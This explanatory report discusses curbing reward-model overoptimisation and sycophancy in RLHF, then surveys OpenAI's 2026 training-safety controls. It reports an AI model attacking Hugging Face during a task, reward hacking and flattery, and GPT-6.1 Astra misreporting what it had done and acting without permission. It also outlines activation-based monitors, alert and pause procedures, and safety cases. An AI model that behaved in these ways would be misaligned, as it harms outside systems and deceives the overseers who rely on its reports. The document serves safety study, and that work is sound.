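Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on a held-out reward model also selects slightly for that model's errors. Selecting among six checkpoints does little harm, but a team that tunes many runs against the same held-out model will gradually overfit to it. Such a team should keep another reward model, or a set of human comparisons, for the final check. The limit on KL divergence could also depend on the amount of preference data, but the formulas proposed so far come from best-of-n sampling rather than policy training.

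### Restraining the optimiser or improving the reward

Researchers disagree about whether to limit how far the optimiser can go or to correct the reward it maximises. Wang and colleagues favour correcting the reward and argue that limiting the optimiser also suppresses valuable improvements. They acknowledge that correction usually takes more data, more models or extra stages of training.

A team can restrain optimisation without knowing what is wrong with the reward. A KL limit or an early stop restricts even behaviours that no test covers, whereas a team can write a penalty only for a behaviour that someone has noticed. Stopping early also needs no new labels and saves computation, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it protected quality about as well as an explicit KL penalty.

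The case for correcting the reward is strongest when, among the reference model's own responses, those with the unwanted behaviour already score higher. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 above every correction. At β = 0.5, agreement rises to 54%. Keeping it below 31% would require a β of about 10.6. At that β, a one-point lead raises a better answer's odds by only 10%, so training would achieve almost nothing. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of each agreeing response keeps agreement at 30% for every β and leaves all other score differences intact.

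Shapira and colleagues derive this correction in general. For each prompt with a false claim, it subtracts

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big)$$

from the scores of agreeing responses. In the earlier example, where a few charming responses scored 4, λ is 0.80 at β = 1. Of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected optimum has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected one. Because a separate λ for every prompt would be costly and might not carry over to new prompts, they also derive a single value for all prompts with false claims.

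They did not train a model with the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The correction also needs a program that detects agreement, which is difficult when a response shows agreement only through which points it mentions. Training will favour any subtle flattery that the detector misses.

Whether to correct the reward or limit optimisation depends on when the reward model starts to favour the unwanted behaviour. If it already gives higher scores to those of the reference model's responses that agree with the user, even slight optimisation increases agreement, so correcting the reward is the better remedy. If the reward model goes wrong only on responses unlike its training data, early training is beneficial, and limiting optimisation gives the team time to collect new comparisons. A corrected reward is still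 a proxy, so teams that fix the errors they know about also need to limit optimisation in case there are others.

### What OpenAI discloses about its training runs

OpenAI published several accounts of its controls on reinforcement learning in 2026, after one of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. They mainly concern agents that can run code and use tools, whose reward hacking can do more direct harm than flattery in a chat.

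In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. The company restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

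OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of runs in which models use tools. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators then read the suspicious cases. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports additional controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking and deception.

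OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to reach for AI models.

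Several of the guidelines concern the reward directly. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them as follows:

- Avoid reinforcing reward hacks, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.
- Check training data with both AI agents and people.
- Track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
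- Keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model has served as a grader or produced training data. Otherwise, its faults could pass into later models through their rewards.

OpenAI's guidelines also assign responsibility for decisions, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto a run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause with controlled experiments, and the company publishes its findings. OpenAI said it was already putting these recommendations into practice.

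The company also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* interview, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and sometimes acted without asking permission. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The interview does not address whether faults in the reward caused Astra's problems.

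In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also argued that frontier training should have no live internet access. Outside organisations will check some of its claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data and checkpoints to test the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.

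Critics doubt that such documents can be relied on heavily. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when safeguards stop it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under commercial pressure to approve. Westover also objects that safety cases which only block deployment come too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply to training runs, but they do not provide a method for showing convincingly that such a model is safe.
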